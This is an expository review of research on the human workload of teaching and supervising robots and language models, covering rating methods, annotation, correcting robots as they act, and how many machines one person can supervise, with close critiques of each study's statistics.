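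The two kinds of rating differed more clearly in how far people agreed. In a second experiment, two groups of 18 watched a robot make tea. In one video, the robot dropped the cup at the beginning and carried on. By the last step, progress ratings averaged 23 and scalar ratings 91, presumably because people who gave scalar ratings were judging the latest movement and ignoring the missing cup. Across the video, the standard deviation between people averaged 15.6 points for progress ratings and 28.3 for scalar ratings. Everyone rating progress can use the task's start and finish as reference points, whereas people giving scalar ratings each have to decide what counts as "good".

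Comparisons also avoid the problem of personal standards. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) had 30 people teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The robot started from one failed demonstration, in which an experimenter had guided its arm. Half of the participants then rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the other half chose the better of two attempts. The session ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

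| Result | Stars | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (1–5) | 1.91 | 2.06 |
| Teaching time | 389 s | 432 s |
| Attempts until the first catch | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| Share of attempts that were catches | 18% | 30% |

The workload scores correspond to about 23 for stars and 27 for comparisons on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference isn't significant (p = 0.7). A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from 8 points lower for comparisons to 15 points lower for stars. The robot did learn faster from comparisons. This advantage disappeared when Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with cameras that measured the distance between ball and cup, so they attribute the faster learning to better feedback from people.

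One reason may be that people's standards for star ratings change as they go. Several people in the star group at first gave top marks when the ball only came close to the cup, then became stricter once the robot had caught it. People who compared two attempts didn't need a constant standard, although some complained that the movements were too similar to tell apart.

Researchers can easily mistake better feedback for feedback that is easier to give. The workload scores in this experiment don't show that users found it easier to compare two movements than to rate one, and the usability ratings showed no significant difference. *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025) nonetheless cites the experiment as showing that users found comparing easier.

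Both groups had low scores. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that participants may not have wanted to admit that the task was demanding. The scores also don't include the work of the experimenter, who had to stop the ball from swinging before every attempt.

### How many judgements replace a demonstration?

A cheap judgement can be an expensive way to teach if the machine needs a great many of them. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, describe the value of an input as its information gain, the amount by which it is expected to reduce the machine's uncertainty:

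Information gain = H(ω) − E[H(ω | c)]

Here ω stands for the unknown settings of the machine's model, H measures the uncertainty about those settings, c is the teacher's answer, and E is an average over the answers the teacher might give.

An answer with k possibilities can supply at most log₂ k bits of information, so a thumbs-up or a choice between two attempts supplies no more than 1 bit. Ranking four attempts supplies up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. The ten-step demonstration in the earlier example supplies up to 20 bits, though real demonstrations supply much less than their maximum because the machine could have predicted many of the actions.

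A comparison that takes a fifth of the effort of a demonstration saves nothing if the robot needs ten comparisons to learn as much as it would from one demonstration. NASA-TLX doesn't help with this calculation, because a score of 20 could follow one comparison or a hundred. Cui and colleagues conclude that there is no standard measure of teaching effort for different kinds of input. Researchers have mostly used time, which misses part of the effort, or ratings of mental load, which vary greatly from person to person.

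### The people who train language models

Language models also learn from people who write or edit example answers, rank several answers, or give detailed feedback on one. Companies employ many people to do this, but the few studies that have measured their workload with a questionnaire are small.

The most direct comparison is in *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Three full-time annotators at the Chinese AI company StepFun worked on 21 requests to describe an image, using three methods, each with different software. Two of these were post-editing, in which they rewrote the model's answer until it was good enough to train on, and ranking, in which they put four answers in order and recorded whether the best was good enough.

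With the company's own tool, onPanda, they corrected the answer token by token, a token being a word or part of a word:

1. The annotator reads until the first unsuitable token.
2. The annotator picks a replacement from the model's own suggestions or types one.
3. The software deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text.
4. The annotator reads on and repeats the process until the answer is good enough.

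After finishing, the annotators rated their workload on six scales from 0 to 10.

| Method | Median time | Mean time | Requests with a usable answer | NASA-TLX (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-editing | 681 s | 711 s | 21 of 21 | 6.8 |
| Ranking four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 11 of 21 | 5.4 |
| Token-level correction | 330 s | 516 s | 21 of 21 | 3.1 |

Ranking had about the same median time as token-level correction but a much higher workload score. One annotator found it mentally taxing to keep so much text in mind. The mean times also show that ranking became very slow for difficult requests. When all four answers were bad, the annotator could only say so. Counting all the time spent, ranking took almost 22 minutes per usable answer and token-level correction took less than 9. This measure is harsh on ranking, whose main purpose is to produce comparisons, but token-level correction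 also yielded more comparisons per request (7.4 pairs against 6).

Three annotators are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if all three rated ranking as more demanding than token-level correction, chance alone would make three people agree on which method was more demanding a quarter of the time. The annotators also worked for the company that built the tool, though none had helped develop it. Each method had its own software, so some of the difference may be due to the screen layout rather than the kind of input.

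The result also depends on the model being fairly good. In the company's regular use of the tool, the model wrote 97% of the tokens in accepted answers, while annotators selected 2.1% from its suggestions and typed 0.9%. Yang and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink when a model makes many more mistakes.

More detailed feedback doesn't necessarily raise every part of workload. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. The study tested models rather than training them, but the work is much the same. Each physician rated 150 answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences per answer. At the end, they rated the workload of each method from 1 to 7.

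| Item | Sentence by sentence | Whole answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4.83 | 4.00 | +0.8 |
| Physical demand | 4.33 | 3.67 | +0.7 |
| Mental demand | 4.50 | 4.00 | +0.5 |
| Performance (high means successful) | 6.33 | 6.00 | +0.3 |
| Temporal demand | 3.50 | 3.83 | −0.3 |
| Frustration | 1.50 | 2.50 | −1.0 |

The average of all six items, with the performance item reversed, is almost the same for whole answers (3.33) and single sentences (3.39), but the physicians reported more effort and less frustration when they judged single sentences. Physicians may find it more annoying to give a single score to an answer with one false statement and five true ones than to do extra work. With only six physicians, though, two people's strong opinions could account for the whole difference in frustration.

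Judging sentence by sentence also took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that judging three sentences gave much the same ratings as judging six, and took about as long as judging the whole answer.

When the reading is hard enough, the kind of feedback people give makes little difference to how long it takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people compared two long answers, either by only choosing the better one or by also marking the passages they liked and disliked. Choosing alone took 419 seconds, while choosing and marking took 455, only 9% longer. People had to read both answers closely and find reasons for their preference either way, so marking the passages added little time. Marking was slow and unpopular in the lunar lander results, but those participants had to find a best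 part even if nothing stood out, whereas people who mark passages they dislike are recording an opinion they have already formed. The text experiment measured time, not workload, so it can't show whether marking was more tiring.

None of these studies measured the workload of writing an answer from scratch. The gap is even larger for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software. StepFun's annotators also use onPanda to correct these agents, approving or changing an action before the agent carries it out. The median session lasts about 31 minutes, compared with under two minutes for images and audio. Yang and colleagues did not run a controlled study of correcting agents, so the workload score of 3.1 applies only to describing images.

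## What does it cost to correct a robot while it acts?

Someone correcting a language model's text can pause to think, but a robot usually keeps moving while its teacher decides whether to step in. By the time the teacher takes control, something has already gone wrong. The teacher can leave the robot to do the parts of the task it has already learned, so a correction may take less steering than a full demonstration but still be harder work.

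### The five steps of a correction

Correcting a robot means watching it, noticing an error, taking over, recovering from the error and handing back control. Judging by the definitions of the NASA-TLX items, each step should affect different ratings.

| Step | What the teacher does | Items it should raise most |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Compares the robot's movements with what it should be doing | Mental demand, and frustration if little happens |
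| Noticing an error | Judges whether the robot will fail without help | Mental and temporal demand |
| Taking over | Grabs the arm or the control device in time | Temporal demand, and physical demand with hand guidance |
| Recovering | Gets the robot out of trouble | Mental or physical demand, effort and performance |
| Handing back | Judges whether the robot can continue alone | Mental demand, and frustration if it fails again |

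These are expectations, not measurements. Teachers usually fill in the questionnaire after a series of attempts, so their ratings combine all five steps with long periods when nothing went wrong. Records of what teachers did show the separate steps more clearly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. Participants could push the arm towards a different hole at any time. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. People were more likely to let mistakes pass with the worse robot and more likely to make unnecessary corrections with the better one. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better robot too much and miss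 its mistakes.

A small number of corrections is therefore not a reliable sign of a light workload. People who watch a robot fail three times out of four may stop trying to prevent every failure. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people reported a higher workload when a robot performed its task less accurately.

Noticing an error seems to depend on more than the robot's latest movement. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They watched it from two camera angles and took over with a 3D mouse. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, whether or not the latest action was especially bad. Supervisors therefore have to remember the last few seconds, which probably adds to mental demand. A model based on recent progress predicted the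 takeovers better than one based on single actions, but people intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged.

The same recordings suggest that recovering is difficult, even for people with experience of steering robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the time the task would take after a person's action by the time it would take after the best possible action, so a score of 1 is ideal. Actions during corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 during ordinary demonstrations, and in 30% of interventions the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took over. The ratio probably exaggerates some mistakes, because a few wasted steps raise it much more when the goal is close.

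Wang and colleagues found that when people guided a robot by hand to correct it, more precise corrections went with more physical effort. A tired teacher can therefore save effort by being less careful.

Some robots make it easier for a teacher to take control and give it back. In Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues' *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), a robot arm that restocks supermarket shelves goes slack when it reaches a position its training data don't cover. The teacher can then move it by hand, and it continues by itself once it is back in a position the data cover. The teacher doesn't have to press a button but still has to know when to push the arm.

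### Blending the person's commands with the robot's

BlenDAgger, the method Smith and colleagues developed, keeps using the robot's policy while the person is steering and mixes the two sets of commands:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

If α is 0, the person has full control, as in the human-gated method HG-DAgger. If α is 1, the robot acts alone. The software calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely control all of them at once. It uses three quantities:

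- S, the similarity between the two commands, is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- C, the policy's confidence, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the current situation resembles the training data.
- M, the size of the person's command, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full push on the control device.

An S-shaped function turns these into a target for α:

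f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

target α = f(S, M) × f(C, M)

Suppose the policy is moving the gripper towards a can with a confidence of 0.9, and the teacher pushes the controller gently in the same direction, at 20% of its range. Then α is about 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84, and the robot mostly follows its policy. If the teacher pushes gently in the opposite direction, α drops almost to 0. A full push in any direction also drops α almost to 0, so the teacher can always regain control by pushing harder. To avoid a jolt, the software moves α only halfway to its target at each time step.

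This design matters because a robot that resists correction would exhaust the person correcting it. In a simulated coffee-making task, the arm took a median of 0.20 seconds to come within 20% of the direction and speed the person wanted, compared with 0.15 seconds for HG-DAgger. When Smith and colleagues fixed α at 0.5, the delay rose to 1.15 seconds.

They tested the method on 14 novices, whose experience controlling robot arms averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each person worked on one of two tasks with a real arm. One was the task with the can and the cupboard, and in the other the robot had to pick up a scoop, put some almonds in a bag without spilling any and return the scoop to a napkin. Everyone practised with both methods, then used each to correct two policies, one trained only on demonstrations and one that had already had a round of expert corrections. The order of the methods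 varied between people. After each set of attempts, they completed the weighted NASA-TLX and answered some other questions.

Smith and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, like those in the comparison of progress and scalar ratings. They count a factor above 3 as evidence that the methods differ, a factor below 0.333 as evidence against a difference, and anything in between as inconclusive.

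| Outcome | Bayes factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time for successful attempts | 13.32 | Shorter with BlenDAgger |
| Time steps spent intervening | 20.48 | Fewer with BlenDAgger |
| Success during the attempts | 0.63 | Inconclusive |
| Weighted NASA-TLX | 0.54 | Inconclusive |
| "Knew when to correct" | 0.43 | Inconclusive |
| "Willing to intervene" | 0.60 | Inconclusive |
| "Robot helped during corrections" | 0.63 | Inconclusive |
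| Perceived smoothness | 0.26 | Evidence against a difference |

A factor of 0.54 means that the workload scores were about 1.9 times as likely if the methods didn't differ as if they did (1 / 0.54). Someone who began by considering both possibilities equally likely would now put the chance of a difference at 0.54 / 1.54, or about 35%. That is too small a change from 50% to conclude that the workload was the same. For completion time, the same calculation gives a 93% chance of a difference. The factors also depend on the size of the difference assumed in the researchers' model, so a value as close to 1 as 0.54 deserves little weight.

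BlenDAgger quite possibly saves time without making the work feel much lighter. Blending changes only what happens once the teacher touches the controls. The teacher still has to watch every attempt and spot every error, and may also have to work out which part of the movement comes from the policy. The smoothness result is a reason not to infer how the work feels from the robot's movements. With BlenDAgger, the arm's commands changed less abruptly at the start and end of corrections, but participants' ratings gave evidence against any difference in how smooth it felt.

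BlenDAgger improved the robot most when two of the paper's authors taught it, giving five rounds of corrections with a virtual-reality controller. The robot then put away the can in 70% of attempts with BlenDAgger and 40% with HG-DAgger, and succeeded with the almonds in 50% and 15%, respectively. Training on the novices' corrections brought smaller gains. The two authors also needed 5.9% less time with BlenDAgger, but there was no reliable difference in how many time steps they spent intervening, and there was evidence against a difference in how hard they pushed. The large improvement in the robot and the reduced steering therefore came from different groups, who used different devices.

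### Is correcting easier than demonstrating from scratch?

BlenDAgger and HG-DAgger are both correction methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether either takes less work than a full demonstration. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares correction with full demonstration, though with simulated drones. Eleven people defended an airport against an intruding drone. In the first round, they controlled all five defending drones by setting points on a map for them to fly to. In the second, a trained policy flew the drones, and people stepped in when they thought it necessary. Each round took 30 to 40 minutes and ended with a NASA-TLX on 21-point scales.

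Correcting was rated significantly better than demonstrating on every item except physical demand. Based on the test statistics, if every rating of demonstrating is paired with every rating of correcting, mental demand was higher for demonstrating in about 93% of pairs, frustration in 90% and temporal demand in 76%. Physical demand was higher for demonstrating in 57% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference, which makes sense because people used a mouse in both rounds.

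Everyone demonstrated before correcting, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The trained drones also outperformed their teachers, stopping the intruder in about 80% of attempts without help, compared with 64% for people in full control. Correcting a policy that good is bound to be fairly easy. A robot that has just started learning would need much more help.

A second comparison was less favourable to helping the learner partway through a task. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), 18 people used a joystick to steer a simulated agent around obstacles to a goal. Each person taught the agent in three ways: with complete demonstrations from starting points the person chose, with complete demonstrations from starting points the agent chose, and with short bursts of help when the agent stopped partway through an attempt and requested the next few steps. The order varied between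 people, and each method used 60 demonstrations or an equivalent number of steps.

| Method | Mental demand | Time compared with the fastest method |
|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations, person chooses the start | 9.06 | 2.2 times as long |
| Short bursts of help partway through | 8.33 | 3.6 times as long |
| Complete demonstrations, learner chooses the start | 4.56 | Fastest |

The short bursts took the most time and were not significantly less mentally demanding than complete demonstrations from freely chosen starting points. Each burst put the person straight into a new situation. Choosing starting points also took thought, because people had to guess what the learner needed, and their guesses varied widely. Temporal demand was lowest on average when people chose the starting points, since they could work at their own pace, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

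The two experiments' results differ partly because they tested different kinds of help. The drone operators decided when to step in and could see trouble developing, whereas the joystick users had to respond when the learner requested help. Labelling the robot's states, as in the original DAgger, is a third kind of help. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) found that people's labels can be highly inconsistent, and argues that labelling is harder for them than teleoperating the robot through the whole task. These studies don't establish a general ratio between the effort of correcting and the effort of demonstrating. Correcting is probably easier when the robot is already competent and the person controls the timing.

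### Letting the learner choose the demonstrations

If the learner asks for the right demonstrations, it may need fewer corrections later. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* tests a method, similar to a school curriculum, in which the learner first asks for demonstrations that start close to the goal, then for ones that start further and further away. The paper compares this with having the learner ask for help wherever it is least certain, which was the fastest method in the joystick study.

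Twenty-six people took part, 13 with each method. Each used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube around an obstacle, and had to produce ten successful demonstrations at the learner's request. The curriculum group's median time was about 40% of the other group's, and everyone in the curriculum group finished faster than anyone in the other group. The curriculum group also had fewer failed attempts, with a median of 5 compared with 11.

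Part of the time saving arose because demonstrations that start next to the goal are short and give the cube less opportunity to hit the obstacle. But the curriculum group also seems to have found the requests easier to follow. About 62% of that group described a progression from easy to hard, while only 8% of the other group recognised that their learner was asking about situations where it lacked confidence.

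None of the six NASA-TLX items differed significantly:

| Item | Curriculum | Asking where uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Physical demand (median) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Temporal demand (median) | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Performance (median) | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Effort (mean) | 9.70 | 9.77 |
| Frustration (median) | 3.0 | 7.0 |

The data don't justify the paper's conclusion that the two methods have the same level of workload. With 13 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effort only if the true difference was about six points or more. Effort was nearly identical in the two groups, but the medians for temporal demand were ten points apart, and a larger experiment might well find a real difference in temporal demand. Many participants also complained about the joystick, which the researchers suspect dominated the ratings and hid any effect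 of the order of requests.

A learner can also show the teacher what it has misunderstood. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot made its best attempt at a movement, then asked for a demonstration that concentrated on the part it didn't understand. Workload tended to be lower with this preview, mainly on the performance and effort items, but the evidence was weak. The work was easy in every version of the experiment, possibly because nobody was under time pressure, so there was little workload to reduce.

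### What happens as the robot does more

Corrections should become rarer as the robot improves. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience taught a robot arm to hang up a mug in three rounds of corrections with 25 attempts each. The share of time they spent intervening, averaged over all attempts up to that point, fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. These averages include the early rounds, so the shares in the last round alone must have been even lower. By the end, 40% to 55% of each operator's attempts had needed no takeover, but somebody still had to watch every attempt.

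Reducing the number of takeovers doesn't necessarily reduce the time a person spends steering by the same proportion. When one person helped a two-armed robot learn to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, they took over 17 times with the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed, compared with 36 times with the alternative. But the share of training time under human control fell only from 25.2% to 18.1%, so the average takeover took up about 50% more of the training time. The robot may have learned to avoid the easy problems first, leaving the person with the ones that take longest to fix.

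An older experiment shows how each part of workload changes when the robot takes over more of the task. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) tested 12 experts. Six had a background in bomb disposal, and six had operated robots for MIT's team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition. Over two days, each used a two-armed robot in another room to move a cylinder, pull a cylinder out of a box, and open a cabinet to press a button inside.

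Operators did this with four interfaces. In the first, they moved a small replica of the robot's arms and watched through cameras. The second added a 3D view of the scene. In the third, they dragged virtual hands to where they wanted the robot's hands to go, and the robot planned the movement and showed a preview for them to approve. In the fourth, the robot also used what it had learned from an earlier demonstration to suggest each movement, and the operator could accept the suggestion or go back to dragging the hands.

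| Item | Ratings when the robot suggested each movement |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | Lower than with each of the other interfaces, in both groups |
| Physical demand | Lower than with each of the others, in both groups |
| Temporal demand | Lower in five of six comparisons, and narrowly short of significance in the sixth |
| Effort | Lower than with each of the others, in both groups |
| Performance | Significantly better in only one comparison, with the virtual hands in the bomb-disposal group |
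| Frustration | Significantly lower in four of six comparisons |

Physical demand fell as soon as the operators stopped moving the replica arms, even without suggestions from the robot. The rest of the workload didn't fall as steadily. Of the four interfaces, dragging virtual hands had the second-lowest overall workload score for the competition team but the highest for the bomb-disposal group. The competition team had used the same software before, while the bomb-disposal group was used to switches, joysticks and camera pictures. The virtual hands were also the slowest interface for both groups. Partial assistance had replaced the physical work with planning on a screen, which was harder for people who had never worked that way.

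Suggestions from the robot removed much of that planning, and the two groups no longer differed significantly in speed. But the robot had already learned these tasks, so people could probably accept most of its suggestions. A robot in its first round of corrections would make more bad suggestions, and checking and rejecting them could take as much effort as steering.

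## How many machines can one person supervise, and for how long?

When a robot needs help only now and then, its supervisor has time to look after others. Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich and gives this formula:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to spend on the robot before leaving it alone again.

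Suppose a robot can sort parcels for 50 seconds by itself and then needs 10 seconds of help. Its fan-out is (50 + 10) / 10 = 6, because the person can help five other robots before the first one needs attention again. If the robot could work alone for twice as long, or if helping it took half as long, fan-out would rise to 11.

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at once, and its inverse is the share of the person's time that one robot takes up. *Plan or not* (2014) calls this share robot attention demand and describes it as a common indicator of mental workload. In its experiment, people worked with a remote search-and-rescue robot and solved puzzles as a secondary task. Fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could make its own plans and 1.66 when it couldn't, so one robot took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without it.

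### Does the estimate hold for a real supervisor?

Other studies have found higher limits. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an experiment by Olsen and Wood in which people gave goals to simulated search robots, and adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites a range of eight to twelve. The limit depends heavily on the task, and the crowdsourcing paper found no limit for some tasks.

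In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated a fan-out and then tested fleets larger and smaller than that number. Six experienced drone pilots each wore a headset showing a miniature 3D city, where simulated drones inspected the walls of five buildings. The drones mostly flew themselves. The pilots relaunched them after charging, sent them to other walls and took manual control when one had a problem, such as losing its GPS signal.

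The calculated fan-out was 10.6 drones. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute missions, in an order that varied between pilots. Afterwards they rated their workload on the Bedford scale, a ten-point scale based on how much mental capacity a person has to spare. The simulation also paused three times per mission so pilots could answer questions from memory, such as how many drones had stopped working and why.

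| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1–10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Waypoints inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Waypoints inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row comes from multiplying the number of drones by the average for each drone.

Each drone was almost as productive in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, but the pilots knew much less about which drones were in trouble. Fan-out can miss this loss of awareness because it estimates how many robots a person can keep working. Productivity per drone fell further with 15 drones, but pilot overload may not have been the cause. The mission had only 532 waypoints, so the larger fleet may have been running out of places to inspect.

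The pilots also changed how they worked as the number of drones increased. One pilot rerouted individual drones to finish the smaller buildings first when supervising five, but concentrated on keeping the fleet safe when supervising 15. Six pilots are too few to locate a limit precisely. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound and consider 5 to 10 a more practical range.

Fan-out also depends on averages, but several robots can fail at the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be supervising ten robots that were still learning. In a task with a test tube, one robot needed 42 seconds of help during 1,365 seconds of work, so ten would take up 10 × 42 / 1,365 = 30.8% of a person's time. The estimates for three other tasks ranged from 8.5% to 23.6%.

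By this calculation, one person could handle more than 30 of the test-tube robots. But according to the paper, the averages don't limit how many robots might call at once or how long they might wait. If the ten robots called at random, about a quarter of the calls would come while another robot already needed help (1 − 0.969⁹ ≈ 0.25). The estimate also comes from recordings of a single robot, so nobody had to work out which of ten robots was calling or remember what it had been doing.

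*Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment in which remote operators helped automated vehicles get past road works. The more requests the operators received, the longer the average wait for help. Waits were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

### Three robots and a memory game

In their work on ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues calculate burden as B = C × (L + I), where C is the number of context switches, L is the delay per switch, and I is the number of actions per intervention. Two methods that require the same amount of steering can therefore have very different burdens if one interrupts the person more often.

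Hoque and colleagues compared four methods in a study of ten people, who used a keyboard to help three simulated robot arms pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. In the three robot-gated methods, participants played a memory game, looking for matching pairs among face-down cards, until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. They helped the robots in the order of their requests, then returned to the game.

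The robot-gated methods differed in when they requested help. SafeDAgger did so when it predicted that the robot's next action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger used a similar test but returned control to the robot only once its actions matched the person's much more closely, which made interventions longer and less frequent. ThriftyDAgger requested help when a situation was unfamiliar or the robot was likely to fail. Under the fourth method, the human-gated HG-DAgger, participants did not play the memory game and watched all three robots continuously.

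The published table gives the total number of actions people took, which equals C × I. Burden is therefore that total plus L for each intervention. The study didn't measure L, so the delays of 0 and 10 steps below are assumptions.

| Method | Interventions | Burden with no delay (human actions) | Burden with a 10-step delay | Tasks completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 304.0 | 5.1 | No game |
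| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 455.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 319.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 258.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

For example, the burden for ThriftyDAgger with a 10-step delay is 179.4 + 10 × 7.9 = 258.4.

ThriftyDAgger has the lowest burden in both columns, and its lead over SafeDAgger grows from 55 steps to 197 when each switch takes 10 steps. Each session lasted only 350 steps, so nobody could have handled a workload of 455, and some of the robots would have stood idle.

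The same table also allows a rough estimate of fan-out. With ThriftyDAgger, the three robots took 793.2 steps on their own and 179.4 under human control, so fan-out was (793.2 + 179.4) / 179.4 = 5.4. Adding the 10-step delay to the interaction time lowers fan-out to 4.1. For SafeDAgger, the same adjustment lowers it from 4.0 to 2.5, too low for one person to supervise three robots. An employer who ignores the time people need to reorient could easily assign them one robot too many.

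The burden formula gives HG-DAgger the second-lowest burden of the four methods, yet participants rated it and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and more frustrating than the other two. Hoque and colleagues think people struggled to keep track of three robots at once, an effort the formula doesn't count. If every step spent watching counted as work, HG-DAgger's burden would be the full 350 steps, the highest of the four when switching causes no delay.

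But the ratings are weak evidence about how demanding it is to watch the robots. Participants played the memory game only with the robot-gated methods, so their ratings may partly describe the game. SafeDAgger frustrated people partly because it kept interrupting their game. A fairer test would have included the game in all four conditions or in none. HG-DAgger sessions also lasted about 13 minutes instead of 10, because the software needed longer to draw three robots at once. Participants rated all four methods from memory at the end, on only these two items.

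The simulation made the work easier by advancing one step at a time and waiting for a key press, so a participant could stop to think while controlling a robot. With three real arms, the other two would have kept moving.

ThriftyDAgger also lets people set a target for how often it calls for help. In a separate training experiment with a target of 1% of time steps, it called in 1.15% of steps because the situation was unfamiliar and in another 0.79% because it was risky. Someone who had planned for 1% would have received almost twice as many calls, because the target applied separately to unfamiliar and risky situations.

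### Giving robots goals instead of steering them

Robots that can find their own way need less steering, but this doesn't necessarily reduce workload. In *HORUS*, Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025) asked 20 people to use two small wheeled robots to search offices and laboratories for five hidden markers. Ten used HORUS, an interface that shows both robots on a map. They could send a robot to a point on the map and drive it themselves in tight spots. The other ten drove the robots by joystick, switching between the two cameras.

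| Measure | HORUS | Driving by joystick |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 8 min 42 s | 11 min 17 s |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Effort (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Overall workload (1–5) | 2.43 | 2.48 |

The overall scores correspond to about 36 and 37 out of 100. The HORUS group finished sooner because they tended to send the robots to different areas, while people with joysticks often drove one robot at a time. The HORUS group may have traded the annoyance of driving for the mental work of coordinating two robots.

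This explanation is uncertain because each group had only ten people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall workload runs from about 20 points lower with HORUS to 18 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adekoya and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in frustration (t = 2.21), but the averages and standard deviations in their table give a t of about 1.8, which isn't significant. The HORUS group also had 18 minutes of training, compared with 7 for the other group.

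A single command can also direct many machines at once, so the supervisor's work doesn't grow with each added machine. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tested a version of this idea based on a shepherd and a sheepdog. In virtual reality, 24 people used one simulated robot to drive a flock of 25 moving dots into a pen. They either steered the robot with a joystick or gave it commands such as "drive", which it carried out by itself.

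With commands, people penned about 20 dots per 90-second trial, compared with 10 when they steered. Raw TLX averaged 9.66 with commands and 11.87 with steering on a 21-point scale, a difference equivalent to about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and one said they liked to be in control at all times.

Looser flocks were harder to pen, but participants didn't report significantly more workload with them. Yadav and colleagues suggest that short, game-like trials may narrow the range of the ratings. The result is also only weak evidence about how many robots a person can supervise, because there was only one robot and nobody had to notice whether any of the 25 dots had broken down.

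### An hour is not a shift

Most of these measurements cover only a few minutes. The pilots flew each drone fleet for seven minutes, and an eight-hour shift is almost 70 times as long. Fatigue could reduce fan-out over a full shift. If the parcel robot's supervisor needs 10 seconds per call in the morning but 15 in the afternoon, fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3, even though the robot hasn't changed.

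Vigilance means staying alert for rare signals over a long time. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) based the conclusion in their title on a review of performance, brain measurements and workload ratings. Supervising a well-trained robot that rarely fails is a similar job, though a moving robot may be more interesting to watch than the simple displays in many vigilance experiments.

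There is little direct evidence about how workload changes during robot work. In *From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in Canada used a virtual-reality controller to move a bottle with two robots, one in the same room and one 10,000 kilometres away in Japan. Workload did not differ significantly between the robots. But people rated mental demand about 15% higher for the second robot they used, whichever one it was. Capy and colleagues take this as a sign that longer use might cause fatigue and require breaks.

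Two tasks of about three minutes each, within a single half-hour visit, are weak evidence for that conclusion. The rise in mental demand had a p-value of 0.037, which is above the 0.0083 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for six items would set. None of the other five items changed significantly between the tasks. Even if the rise is real, it could come from moving to an unfamiliar robot rather than from tiredness.

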